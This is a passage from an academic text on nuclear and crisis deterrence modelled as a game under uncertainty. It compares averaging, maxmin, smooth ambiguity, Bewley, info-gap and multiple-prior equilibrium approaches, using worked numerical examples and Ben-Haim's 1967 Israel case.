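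Suppose the Challenger thinks that p and s are either both 0.8 or both 0.2, with equal chance. For example, the Defender's public might be either furious or indifferent, and a furious public might make a government more likely to be hard and a soft government more likely to call a bluff. R is then 0.96 or 0.36, with a mean of 0.66. If the Challenger averages p and s separately, it gets 0.5 for each and an R of 0.75. The difference, 0.09, is the covariance of p and s. A hard Challenger that would lose about 4.3 in a war instead of 1 has a threshold of 0.7, so it should threaten, but using the separate averages would lead it to hold back.

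The covariance can also be negative. When p is below 1/2 and q is below 0.8, soft Defenders in the solved game resist less often as p rises, which keeps R at 1/2. Suppose the Defender knows p, but the Challenger thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. Soft Defenders resist 44 per cent of the time if p is 0.1 and 17 per cent if it is 0.4. Computing R from the separate averages gives 0.48, so bluffing looks profitable to a soft Challenger, although its expected payoff is actually zero.

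All of this is consistent with Kyburg's point that many joint distributions have the same separate distributions for each variable, so looking at the variables separately can lose information. A Challenger that averages over the joint distribution still needs only the mean of R to make its decision. But its intelligence service must estimate p and s and also judge whether the same circumstances would raise both.

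### Learning about p before acting

Reduction works when the Challenger must choose now. If the Challenger can learn about p first, the spread of p matters as well as its mean.

D'Agostini's boxes show why. Suppose he draws a white ball from the unknown box and puts it back. This rules out the box with no white balls, and the other five now have probabilities of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, because a box with more white balls was more likely to produce one. The chance that the next ball is white rises from 1/2 to 0.73, while for the open box it stays at 1/2. The two boxes are therefore equivalent for a bet on the first draw, but not for someone who can watch a draw before betting.

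Suppose again that soft Defenders always give in, and take two hard Challengers. The first knows that p is 0.91. The second thinks that p is equally likely to be 0.85 or 0.97, so its mean is also 0.91. Both hold back, because 0.91 is just above the cut-off of 10/11. Then a third state, as likely to be hard as the Defender, gives in to a threat from someone else. The first Challenger already knows p, so it still holds back. For the second, this is evidence that p is 0.85, because a state is five times as likely to be soft if p is 0.85 as if it is 0.97. Its mean falls to 0.87, which makes a threat worth 0.43, so it threatens.

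If the uncertain Challenger could learn p exactly, it would threaten when p is 0.85, gaining 0.65, and do nothing when p is 0.97. Learning p therefore has an expected value of 0.325 to it, provided the Defender does not react to its spying.

Whether the Defender should want p to stay secret depends on the mean of p. In this example, the Challenger never threatens if it doesn't know p, but would threaten half the time if it did. If the two possible values were instead 0.85 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.90, the Challenger would always threaten without knowing p, and only half the time if it knew p.

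A Challenger may also expect to learn more about an uncertain probability after making its threat. In Carlson and Dacey's game with the Assassin, let r be the probability that the Assassin attacks a leader who backs down. Suppose a Challenger would lose 12 in a war, 10 by backing down, and 20 by backing down and then being attacked. It prefers war whenever r is above 0.2. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, and the Challenger will find out which before it must escalate or back down, it will back down at 0 and fight at 0.4, for an average loss of 11. Using the mean of r, 0.2, gives a loss of 12. The mean therefore makes threatening look slightly worse than it is, even though the Challenger has not yet learned r when it threatens.

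How uncertain p is depends on which possible discoveries we count. According to Pearl, de Finetti warned that a clever choice of possible evidence can make any probability look as uncertain as we like. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings only if a coin lands heads. Hearing it would settle how the coin landed, but nobody would say that the bell's existence makes the coin's 50 per cent chance any less certain. He therefore counts possible discoveries about an event's causes, and about other possible causes of the evidence already at hand, but not about the event's consequences. He also argues that a doctor's estimate becomes no more certain when a patient refuses to answer questions, even though the doctor will now learn nothing more.

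This account describes confidence well, but a Challenger deciding whether to wait needs a different list. That list should include anything the Challenger could learn before acting, including a leak that directly reveals the Defender's type. It should leave out the state of the Defender's army if the Challenger has no way of learning it.

### When only the analyst is uncertain

If both governments know p but an outside analyst does not, the analyst should find the chance of war in the equilibrium for each possible value of p, then average the results. This can give a very different answer from solving the game once at the mean of p, because the chance of war drops suddenly to zero at p = 10/11.

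Suppose q is 0.4 and the analyst thinks that every value of p from 0.85 to 0.97 is equally likely. Then p has a 49 per cent chance of being below the cut-off. Hard Challengers would threaten in that case, and the chance of war, pq, would average 35 per cent. The overall chance of war is therefore about 17 per cent. An analyst who used only the mean of p, 0.91, would predict no war, because nobody threatens at that value.

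Using the mean probability can also overstate the chance of war. If the probability ranges from 0.85 to 0.95, using the mean of 0.90 gives a 36 per cent chance of war, while averaging over the range gives 21 per cent.

The mean is more reliable away from the cut-off. Between 1/2 and 10/11 the chance of war is pq, which is linear in p, so using the mean of p is accurate for any range within those limits. At p = 1/2 the line bends but does not jump, so the error is smaller than at the cut-off. If q is 1/2 and p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the chance of war averages 30 per cent, while using the mean of p gives 25 per cent. If the analyst is also unsure of q, the covariance of p and q matters too. For example, an arms race that made both governments more likely to be hard would make war more likely than the separate averages suggest.

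The 17 per cent figure depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the players never settle on Steadfast Deterrence, the peaceful equilibrium that also exists whenever p is below 10/11. Giving that equilibrium an even chance would halve the figure, but the game provides no basis for assigning it a probability.

The other assumption is that all values in the range are equally likely. If p is certain to be 0.91, the chance of war is zero. If p is almost certain to be just below 10/11, but has a small chance of being 0.97 that brings the mean up to 0.91, the chance of war is nearly 36 per cent. Both distributions lie within the same range, so an analyst who knows just the mean and the range can conclude only that the chance of war is between zero and 36 per cent.

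## How one player decides without a single probability

An analyst who knows only a range for p can report a range of answers, but a government must still choose whether to threaten or do nothing. Averaging over the range requires saying how likely each value is, and the government may have no grounds for doing so. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under ambiguity.

One decision is enough to compare the decision rules. A hard Challenger believes that p lies between 0.84 and 0.96. Soft Defenders give in, so R equals p and a threat is worth 10 − 11p, which is 0.76 at the bottom of the range, 0.10 at the midpoint and −0.56 at the top. Doing nothing is worth 0 whatever p is, so a Challenger that acts on the midpoint threatens. The example keeps the Defender's behaviour fixed because finding an equilibrium is harder when both players face ambiguity. As before, the worked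 figures are original calculations.

### Ellsberg's urns

The modern study of ambiguity goes back to a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). Ellsberg published it while advising the US government on nuclear deterrence. Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person bets on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns and wins $100 if correct.

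Most of the people he asked preferred urn A, whichever colour they were betting on. No probability fits this pattern. Someone who prefers to bet on black from urn A must think that black has less than an even chance in urn B. By the same reasoning, they must think that red also has less than an even chance there, but the two chances have to add up to one. D'Agostini's audiences made the same choice with his boxes.

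On the averaging view, this choice is a mistake. Ellsberg disagreed, because many people kept to their choice after thinking it over and seeing which axioms it broke. One of them was Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms. In Ellsberg's view, such people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, though they do not expect the worst.

He turned this into a rule. The player calculates an action's expected payoff at its best estimate of the probability and at the least favourable probability it considers possible. It then takes a weighted average of the two, where the weight on the first, ρ (rho), measures its confidence in the estimate. If the Challenger's estimate is 0.90, a threat is worth 0.10ρ − 0.56(1 − ρ), which is positive only when ρ is above about 0.85. With ρ at 0.8, the Challenger acts as if p were 0.912 and does not make the threat.

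### Judging by the worst case

The best-known rule is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, derived from assumptions about preferences. The player has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single prior, and ranks actions by

value of an action = the lowest expected payoff it has under any distribution in C.

For the Challenger, the lowest value of 10 − 11p is −0.56, so it does not threaten. It acts as if it were certain that p was 0.96.

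The argument for this apparent pessimism is based on hedging. Suppose someone who must bet on urn B tosses a fair coin to choose the colour. Their chance of winning is then exactly 1/2, whatever the urn contains. Mixing two ambiguous bets has produced an unambiguous one, which a person who dislikes ambiguity should welcome.

The standard theory rules this out through its independence axiom, which requires that if you prefer one action to another, you still prefer it after mixing both in the same way with any third action. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third action has a guaranteed payoff and so cannot serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good actions is at least as good as either. They prove that anyone who satisfies these two axioms and a few uncontroversial ones chooses as if by the maxmin rule. Unless the person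 is indifferent between all actions, only one closed and convex set C fits their choices.

Flipping a coin does not help the Challenger, though. If it threatens on heads and does nothing on tails, the mixture is worth −0.28 at p = 0.96, which is half the loss from threatening but still worse than doing nothing. To hedge, the Challenger would need an action whose payoff rises with the probability that the Defender is hard.

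Maxmin ignores the good end of the range. Alpha-maxmin, a milder rule that goes back to work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, gives the worst case a weight w and the best case the rest. A threat is then worth 0.76(1 − w) − 0.56w, or 0.76 − 1.32w. This is negative once w is above about 0.58, so slightly more pessimism than optimism is enough to stop the Challenger. Equal weights give the same value as the midpoint. In this example, alpha-maxmin can reproduce any result of Ellsberg's rule with some w of at least 1/2. A w below 1/2 describes people who prefer the unknown urn. Ellsberg met a few of them and thought them no less reasonable than the majority.

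### Smooth ambiguity

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, go back to second-order probabilities but change how the player uses them. The player first works out the expected payoff of an action at each possible p. It then passes each of these expected payoffs through an increasing function φ (phi), and averages the results using its second-order probabilities, μ (mu):

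value of an action = the μ-average of φ(expected payoff at p).

If φ is a straight line, this gives the same ranking as ordinary averaging, and only the mean of p matters. If φ is concave, a loss in expected payoff counts for more than an equal gain, so the player dislikes uncertainty about p itself. Economists have long used concave functions in the same way to model dislike of ordinary risk.

Klibanoff and colleagues single out φ(u) = −exp(−ku) as the case of constant ambiguity aversion, where a larger k means more aversion. With this function, if the Challenger thinks p is equally likely to be 0.84 or 0.96, a threat has the value −½[exp(−0.76k) + exp(0.56k)] and doing nothing has the value −1. The Challenger therefore holds back when k is above about 0.47.

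If the right probability is equally likely to make an action worth 1 more or 1 less than expected, a player with k = 0.47 would give up about 0.23 to be rid of this uncertainty. A less averse Challenger, with k = 0.1, treats the threat as equivalent to a certain gain of 0.08. At k = 2 it is equivalent to a certain loss of 0.25, and at k = 10 to a loss of 0.49. As k grows, the equivalent value approaches the maxmin value of −0.56. Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

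The spread of p now matters as well as its mean. If every value between 0.84 and 0.96 is equally likely, the mean is still 0.90, but the Challenger holds back only when k is above about 1.4. The decision looked far more uncertain when only the two end values were possible.

The smooth rule has the advantage of separating what a player believes, μ, from how much the player minds being unsure, φ. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the maxmin set does not distinguish the two, since one player may have a wider set than another because it knows less or because it is more cautious. The difference matters to a Defender deciding how to influence the Challenger, because releasing evidence about p might narrow a set that is wide from lack of knowledge but would do little to one that is wide from caution. The smooth rule's drawback is that the Challenger must again supply a distribution over p, which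 it could not do in the first place.

### When the probabilities disagree

The economist Truman Bewley proposed instead that a player should prefer one action to another only if it is better at every probability in the set. The Challenger's range includes values of p below 10/11, where threatening is better, and values above it, where threatening is worse. The Challenger therefore prefers neither action, which means its preferences are incomplete.

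The player still has to act, so Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that a player keeps to its status quo unless some alternative is better at every probability in its range. A Challenger that has not yet made a threat therefore doesn't make one. It would threaten if the whole range of p lay below 10/11, for example between 0.80 and 0.90.

Now suppose the Challenger inherited a policy of threatening and is considering whether to drop it. With the same payoffs and range, inertia keeps the threat in place. So the bias favors whatever policy a government already has, which need not be peaceful. It is also unclear what counts as the status quo for a Defender that has just received a threat, because the old situation is no longer available.

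*Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines Bewley's rule with maxmin, using the same set of probabilities for both. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative at every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's worst case. Under these definitions, holding back is the subjectively rational choice for the Challenger, but neither choice is objectively rational. This seems to fairly describe a government whose advisers all accept the range of probabilities but still disagree about what to do.

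### Ben-Haim's info-gap rule

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer, developed a rule that needs neither a second-order probability nor a fixed range. In *Uncertainty and Deterrence*, he objects that the probabilities game theorists use to represent a leader's ignorance are too structured, even when they are called subjective. He also rejects aiming for the best outcome, arguing that under severe uncertainty nobody knows which option will produce it.

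His alternative has two steps. The player decides what outcome it must have, and then chooses the action that would still deliver that outcome if its estimates were as wrong as possible. Call the minimum acceptable payoff c, and let h be the largest error in p that the Challenger considers. Starting from an estimate of 0.90, a threat is worth at least 0.10 − 11h. It therefore delivers c for errors up to

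h = (0.10 − c) / 11.

Ben-Haim calls this largest tolerable error the robustness of the action. If the Challenger can accept a payoff of 0, it does nothing, because doing nothing meets that requirement whatever the error, while a threat meets it only if the error is at most 0.009. If the Challenger needs at least 0.05, it threatens, because doing nothing never yields that much and a threat does as long as the error is no more than about 0.005. A government that cannot accept the status quo will therefore make a threat even when it has almost no margin for error.

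Here the player fixes the payoff it needs and compares how much error in the estimate each option allows, whereas under maxmin it fixes the range of probabilities and compares worst cases. The method still depends on a starting estimate, even though it is meant for situations where that estimate may be badly wrong. If the estimate were 0.92 instead of 0.90, a threat would yield less than 0 even if the estimate were exactly right.

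Ben-Haim applies the rule to a state deciding whether to start a war. In his main case, waiting looks better because the rival probably won't attack, but its outcome is more uncertain because the state might have misread the rival. Waiting has the better worst case if the state's estimates are slightly wrong, but attacking does if the errors are large enough. A state that can accept only a low level of damage should therefore wait, while one that can accept more gets a larger margin for error by attacking. Deterrence can then fail even though both sides prefer peace on their best information.

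His example is Israel in 1967. Egypt had moved a large force into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Egypt had also sent troops into the Sinai in February 1960 but withdrawn them within weeks, which was a reassuring precedent. The United States had made clear that it would not support an Israeli attack. But Israel's airfields were few and vulnerable, so waiting could have been disastrous if the precedent was misleading. On 4 June, 12 of the 14 cabinet ministers voted to attack the next morning.

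Ben-Haim claims only that the ministers could have reasoned in his terms, not that they did. Either way, the example is weak evidence for the method, because he draws his curves without numbers and says the level of damage at which they cross is unknown. The same diagram would also have explained a cabinet vote to wait, with a lower level of acceptable damage.

### Caution favours the surer payoff

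So far caution has mostly kept the peace, but it has the opposite effect on a soft Defender that has received a threat and is unsure of x, the probability that the Challenger is hard. Resisting is worth 10 − 25x to this Defender, and giving in is worth −10 whatever x is.

Suppose x lies between 0.70 and 0.88. The midpoint, 0.79, is just below the threshold of 0.8, and resisting there is worth −9.75, so a Defender that acts on the midpoint resists. At x = 0.88, the worst case, resisting is worth −12, so a Defender that follows maxmin gives in. The other rules also make the Defender more inclined to give in, though it may still resist under each of them.

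| Rule | Hard Challenger holds back if | Soft Defender gives in if |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the midpoint | Never | Never |
| Ellsberg's rule | Confidence ρ is below 0.85 | Confidence ρ is below 0.89 |
| Maxmin | Always | Always |
| Alpha-maxmin | Worst case weighs more than 0.58 | Worst case weighs more than 0.56 |
| Smooth rule, two end values equally likely | k is above 0.47 | k is above 0.10 |
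| Unanimity with inertia | It currently makes no threat | Giving in is its existing policy |
| Info-gap, starting from the midpoint | It can accept 0 | It can accept −10 |

The smooth rule produces the largest gap between the two players. The Defender's best and worst cases are 4.5 points apart, compared with 1.32 for the Challenger, so a much smaller k is enough to change the Defender's decision. If both players dislike ambiguity equally, with k = 0.3 on these payoff scales, the Challenger threatens, the Defender gives in, and deterrence fails.

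The Challenger's restraint and the Defender's surrender both have payoffs that do not depend on the uncertain probability. Caution about probabilities favours the action with the surer payoff, so it supports deterrence only when that action is leaving the rival alone.

Waiting can be less certain than making a threat, and caution can then lead a player to start a crisis. Suppose a Challenger knows that p is 0.95, so a threat is worth −0.45. If it waits, its rival may strike first, leaving the Challenger with a payoff of −15. The Challenger puts the chance of this between zero and 5 per cent. Suppose also that a threat would remove this danger. At the midpoint of the range, waiting is worth −0.375, so the Challenger waits. Under maxmin, it uses the worst case, where waiting is worth −0.75, so it threatens.

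Strategists often claim that uncertainty deters, which is true of doubt about what would follow an attack. Ben-Haim quotes the Israeli strategist Yehoshafat Harkabi, who wrote that doubt deters and certainty does not. But Ben-Haim's own analysis implies that doubt about what would follow restraint weakens deterrence, and he concludes that greater uncertainty can make war either more or less likely. A Defender that wants to use ambiguity to deter should therefore leave its rival unsure how it would respond to an attack but certain what it will do if nobody attacks.

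### Whether such caution is rational

These rules might describe how governments behave and still be bad advice. The oldest objection is that anyone who doesn't use a single probability is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that they accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Kyburg's argument for averaging relied on this kind of threat.

The maxmin rule escapes the Dutch book argument, which assumes a person who will take one side or the other of a bet at any price. A maxmin player accepts a bet only if its expected gain is not negative at any probability in the set. The same is then true of any collection of such bets, so the collection cannot be certain to lose. With p between 0.84 and 0.96, the Challenger would pay up to 0.84 for a ticket worth 1 if the Defender is hard, would sell such a ticket for no less than 0.96, and would not trade at prices in between.

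Caution can still make the Challenger miss a sure gain. Suppose it is offered that ticket for 0.89 and, separately, a ticket for 0.10 that pays 1 if the Defender is soft. It refuses both because each fails the worst-case test on its own. Together they would have cost 0.99 and paid 1 for certain. A Challenger that considered both offers at once would accept them, so this is a problem for players who decide piece by piece, as governments often do.

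Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) raise the more serious objection in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*. They argue that if Ellsberg's choices count as rational, so must behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding information or letting irrelevant sunk costs affect a decision.

Suppose the Challenger knows that p is exactly 0.90, so a threat is worth 0.10. The Defender is about to appoint an army chief from either its northern or its southern command, with equal chance. The Challenger knows that the choice is related to the government's resolve, but not in which direction. After either appointment, p could be anything from 0.85 to 0.95, as long as the two values average 0.90.

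A maxmin Challenger would threaten before the announcement. Afterwards, the worst case from threatening is −0.45 whichever general gets the job, so it holds back. Because it can foresee this, it would give up as much as 0.10 in payoff to avoid hearing the news. A Challenger that averages, and thinks both directions equally likely, would keep p at 0.90 and threaten anyway.

The maxmin Challenger could decide in advance to threaten no matter what is announced. That plan is worth 0.10 at every probability the Challenger considers possible. But if the northern general gets the job, keeping to the plan means giving weight to what a threat would have been worth under the southern general, who can no longer be appointed. Ignoring the announcement in this way looks odd, as does choosing not to hear it.

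Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that such results come from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity, and do not show that the theories are illegitimate. The example partly supports him, because the Challenger cannot trust its later self to carry out a plan it now thinks good. People who know they will be tempted also restrict their choices in advance.

In 2003 Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed limiting the maxmin player to sets of probabilities that do not produce such conflicts. In the example, the Challenger would have to allow for both appointments being bad news, which puts p between 0.85 and 0.95 from the start. It would then hold back both before and after the announcement. Its behaviour becomes consistent, but only because it discards its knowledge that p is 0.90. This repair also works only if the order of news is fixed, and in a crisis nobody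 knows what will come to light next. The objection to maxmin has little force for a single decision with no news on the way, but it is hard to dismiss for a government with an intelligence service.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein also offer an explanation of the urn choices that doesn't require changing the standard theory. In ordinary life, somebody who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them. People learn to avoid such bets and then apply the habit to an experiment where nobody is cheating. The argument is somewhat weaker in deterrence, where the rival does try to manipulate what the Challenger sees. Even so, a modeller could keep a single probability by including that suspicion in the game, with a Defender that chooses its signals.

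The remaining difficulty is where the set of probabilities comes from. Under maxmin, only the top of the Challenger's range matters, so the decision depends on whether the range includes values above 10/11. A sufficiently cautious adviser can always propose such a value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives a unique set from a person's preferences, but this does not help a government asking for advice, which does not yet have settled preferences. Nehring (2016) makes a deeper criticism. He argues that such a theorem redescribes a pattern of behaviour in compact mathematical form, and that formal inference alone cannot recover the beliefs behind that behaviour. The set that fits a cautious Challenger's choices need not be the set of values that its evidence leaves open.

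The smooth rule has a similar problem. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give it a later foundation and study the special case in which the player believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That assumption fits an urn, because enough draws would reveal its contents, but it doesn't fit a single crisis, because one outcome cannot reveal p.

No rule has won general acceptance. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys a large literature on beliefs that no single prior can express, and none of the models in it is as widely accepted as Savage's theory once was. The objections give a government reason to distrust any recommendation that depends on exactly where its range ends, though they do not show that it must settle on one value of p. In the Challenger's case, lowering the top of the range from 0.96 to 0.90 is enough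 to change the recommendation from restraint to a threat.

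## Equilibrium when both sides face ambiguous probabilities

A cautious Defender is more likely to give in to a threat if the Challenger behaves as before. But a Challenger that knows the Defender is cautious has a reason to bluff more often, and the Defender should then take threats less seriously. To find the equilibrium, we have to solve the game for two players who each have a range of probabilities.

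The usual definition of equilibrium assumes that players average over a single prior, so it doesn't apply here. *Extensive Form Games with Uncertainty Averse Players* points out that theorists who drop this assumption must also redefine equilibrium. They have to say what counts as a best reply, how players update a range of probabilities after a threat, and whether a player will carry out its original plan. The figures for the running example are again original calculations.

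### Best replies and updating with a set of priors

In *Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, Kajii and Ui (2004) give each player a set of priors. Each player sees their private information, updates these priors, and then chooses by the maxmin rule.

In the ordinary theory, a player randomises only if it is indifferent between the actions, because a mixture is worth the average of its parts. Under maxmin, a mixture can be worth more than any of its parts, as when a coin toss hedges a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn. The theorist must therefore decide whether players can commit to a coin toss. Kajii and Ui define one equilibrium in which they can, and another in which each player picks a single action and the mixture only describes what its rival expects. They prove that both kinds exist in every game with finitely many players, actions and states.

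Kajii and Ui also compare two ways of updating. A player who updates prior by prior applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. A player who uses maximum likelihood keeps only the priors under which the observed event was most likely, and updates those. They treat the updating rule as part of the game, so each player knows which rule the other uses.

### The running example with two ranges

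If both sides know that p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, soft Challengers bluff one time in six (b = 1/6), soft Defenders resist with probability 0.375, and the chance of war is 0.20.

If the Defender knows only that q lies between 0.3 and 0.5, it responds to a threat by applying Bayes' rule to each value in that range. A soft Defender that resists does worst against a hard Challenger, so its worst case is the highest x, which occurs at q = 0.5. It is indifferent between resisting and giving in when that x equals 0.8, which requires b = 1/4. Maximum likelihood gives the same answer because a threat is also most likely when q is 0.5.

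Soft Challengers therefore bluff more often, but soft Defenders resist as often as before. If the true value of q is 0.4, the chance of a threat rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The chance of war stays at 0.20 because the extra threats all come from soft Challengers, who back down when they meet resistance.

Suppose instead that the Defender knows q but the Challenger knows only that p lies between 0.1 and 0.3. A soft Challenger's worst case is p = 0.3, and it is willing to bluff only if the total chance of resistance in that case is at most 1/2. Soft Defenders must then resist with probability (0.5 − 0.3)/0.7, or 0.286. The frequency of threats does not change. If p is actually 0.2, the total chance of resistance is 0.43 and the chance of war is about 0.17.

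| What the players know | Soft Challengers bluff | Soft Defenders resist | Chance of a threat | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers exactly | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Defender has only a range for q | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Challenger has only a range for p | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Each has only a range for the other | 0.25 | 0.286 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The ranges have to be common knowledge. A soft Challenger can choose the right rate of bluffing only if it knows that the Defender's range ends at 0.5. So the model replaces Harsanyi's assumption that both sides know a probability with the assumption that both know a range, which seems only slightly more realistic for hostile governments.

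### Why the replies offset caution

If the Challenger's behaviour were fixed at b = 1/6, a Defender that feared q might be 0.5 would always give in. In equilibrium, however, it resists as often as a Defender that knows q exactly, because soft Challengers would all bluff if it resisted less. Each player's payoffs and fears determine how often a soft opponent bluffs or resists, so making one player more cautious changes what the other does.

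A Challenger can gain from being known to be cautious. If soft Defenders kept resisting with probability 0.375, a soft Challenger that feared p might be 0.3 would never bluff. Every threat would then be genuine, so soft Defenders would stop resisting. In equilibrium, soft Defenders resist just rarely enough that a bluff breaks even in the Challenger's worst case. At the true value of p = 0.2, a bluff is worth about 1.4 on average, compared with zero when the Challenger knows p.

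This offsetting works only while the other player has room to adjust. Suppose p is 0.2 and the Defender thinks q could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.85. To keep a soft Defender indifferent at q = 0.85, soft Challengers would have to bluff more than 100 per cent of the time. Instead, they all bluff and soft Defenders always give in. If q is in fact 0.6, the chance of war is 0.12, compared with 0.30 in a game where the Defender knows q. The chance that the status quo survives falls from a quarter to zero, and the Defender gives in 80 per cent of the time. This range can also undermine Steadfast Deterrence, the equilibrium in which nobody threatens because soft Defenders would resist. A soft Defender that treats an unexpected threat as an accident, and so leaves its range for q unchanged, would give in at q = 0.85.

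At the other extreme, a Challenger that thinks p lies between 0.84 and 0.96 never threatens, just as it didn't when the Defender's behaviour was fixed. Soft Defenders already never resist, so they can't encourage it to threaten by resisting less. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.4, the Challenger's ambiguity cuts the chance of war from 0.36 to zero. The single-player analysis of caution is therefore most reliable when one side can't adjust its behaviour any further, and least reliable when both sides are mixing.

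### When a player abandons its own plan

In the running example, the Defender keeps to its plan after a threat arrives because q = 0.5 is its worst case both before and after the threat. The maxmin Challenger awaiting news of the army chief could not count on keeping to its plan once the news arrived. Kajii and Ui show how such a reversal of plans can support an equilibrium.

In one of their examples, two players each choose between a joint venture and a safe option. The second player gets 3 from the venture if the first joins, 0 if the first does not, and 1 from the safe option. The world is in state 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The first player knows the state, always joins in state 2, and wants to match the second player's choice in states 1 and 3. The second player sees only a signal, which is low in state 1 and high in state 3. In state 2 the signal may be either,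 with unknown probabilities.

Suppose the second player always plays safe, so the first player joins only in state 2. After a low signal, the second player's worst case is that state 2 never produces low signals, which would mean that the state is 1 and the venture is worth nothing. After a high signal, the worst case is likewise that state 2 never produces high signals. The second player therefore plays safe after either signal, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

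But the two fears cannot both be true, because state 2 must produce one signal or the other. Before seeing the signal, the second player can calculate that always joining the venture is worth 1.5 whatever the odds, compared with 1 for playing safe. It would like to commit to joining, but it knows that it will prefer to play safe after either signal. No single prior in the set supports this equilibrium. Maximum likelihood doesn't support it either, because it would lead the second player to join.

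Prior-by-prior updating can also magnify a small risk. In another of their examples, a player who takes an action loses 2 if an event occurs and gains 1 otherwise. If the event has a probability of 1 per cent, the action looks good in advance. The player then receives a signal whose connection with the event is unclear, and its range of probabilities for the event widens to between about 0.5 and 100 per cent, so it refuses the action whichever signal it gets. Its opponent, who has no doubts about the event's probability, has to adapt. A government that updated in this way could respond to almost any confusing report during a crisis by preparing for the worst.

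### Three properties that exclude ambiguity about types

Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, proves that such conflicts are hard to avoid. He considers three properties that the ordinary theory has:

- Dynamic consistency: a player that would prefer one plan to another after every possible signal also prefers it beforehand.
- Consequentialism: after a signal, a player ignores what would have happened under other signals, and updates without regard to its opponents' strategies.
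- Common ex ante behaviour: before learning their types, all players rank uncertain prospects in the same way, apart from their tastes. This generalises the common prior.

If players have all three properties and believe every combination of types is possible, they must act as if they had a single probability distribution over one another's types. Dynamic consistency requires a maxmin player's set of priors to fit that player's information. When all players share one set, it must fit everyone's information at once, which leaves no ambiguity about types. The theorem covers preferences over every conceivable pattern of payoffs, so a particular game can avoid the conflict, as the running example does.

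Kajii and Ui give up dynamic consistency. In *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, Pahlke (2022) keeps dynamic consistency by letting the players' sets of priors differ. In *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, Hill (2020) argues that the conflict disappears if theorists consider the contingencies a decision maker actually plans for, instead of a list fixed independently of those plans.

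Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, give up consequentialism. Their players follow the smooth decision rule, in which a concave function φ represents dislike of ambiguity. In their basic equilibrium, each player's whole plan must be best before the game starts, given the other players' plans. They then add sequential optimality, which also requires the rest of the plan to be best at every point in the game, given some belief at that point. This excludes threats that a player would never want to carry out.

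Sequential optimality does not assume any way of updating. But Hanany and colleagues prove that every plan that satisfies it is also best for players who update by what they call the smooth rule for updating. For each candidate distribution,

new weight ∝ old weight × chance of the observation × φ′(payoff expected before) / φ′(payoff expected after),

where φ′ is the slope of φ and ∝ means "is proportional to". Without the last factor this is Bayes' rule. The slope is steeper at low payoffs, so a distribution gains weight if the player expected to do badly under it before the observation, and loses weight if the player expects to do badly under it afterwards. The correction keeps the player's caution the same before and after the news.

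In the running example, suppose the Defender thinks q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, and has constant ambiguity aversion with k = 0.3. It then acts as if q were about 0.43, and soft Challengers bluff 19 per cent of the time. They would bluff about 17 per cent of the time against a Defender that averages the two values of q, and 25 per cent against a maxmin Defender. After a threat, the smooth rule raises the weight on q = 0.5 from 50 to 63 per cent, while Bayes' rule would raise it to only 58. If the Defender used Bayes' rule, soft Challengers would bluff 18 per cent of the time, and the Defender would resist more often than it would have planned.

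The gap is small here, but Hanany and colleagues construct a game in which it leads to a clear mistake. A player can opt out, or go in and then choose between two actions. Going in and choosing the second action beats opting out in every state. A player who uses Bayes' rule still opts out some of the time, because they foresee that once in, they would toss a coin between the two actions. Under sequential optimality, the player goes in and chooses the second action.

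However, the smooth rule makes beliefs depend on payoffs. As Hanany and colleagues acknowledge, Siniscalchi and others object that ambiguity should reflect only what a player knows. Under this rule, the Defender's estimate of q after a threat depends partly on how much a hard Challenger would hurt the Defender. Hanany and colleagues can reply that their theorem describes players only as if they used the rule, and that the rule correctly identifies which plans are best. The rule is therefore a good way to solve games, but it is a poor way to write intelligence estimates because an intelligence service that used it would let its fear of a hard Challenger affect its estimate of how likely one is.

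### How ambiguity creates new equilibria

When probabilities are ambiguous, a threat to punish only one of two parties can deter both. Hanany and colleagues adapt an example in which a large country wants two small countries to negotiate peace. If they make peace, the large country favours one of them, which gets a payoff of 5 while the other gets 4. If either walks out, the large country can punish one, which gets 0 while the other gets 10, or stay neutral, in which case both get 6.

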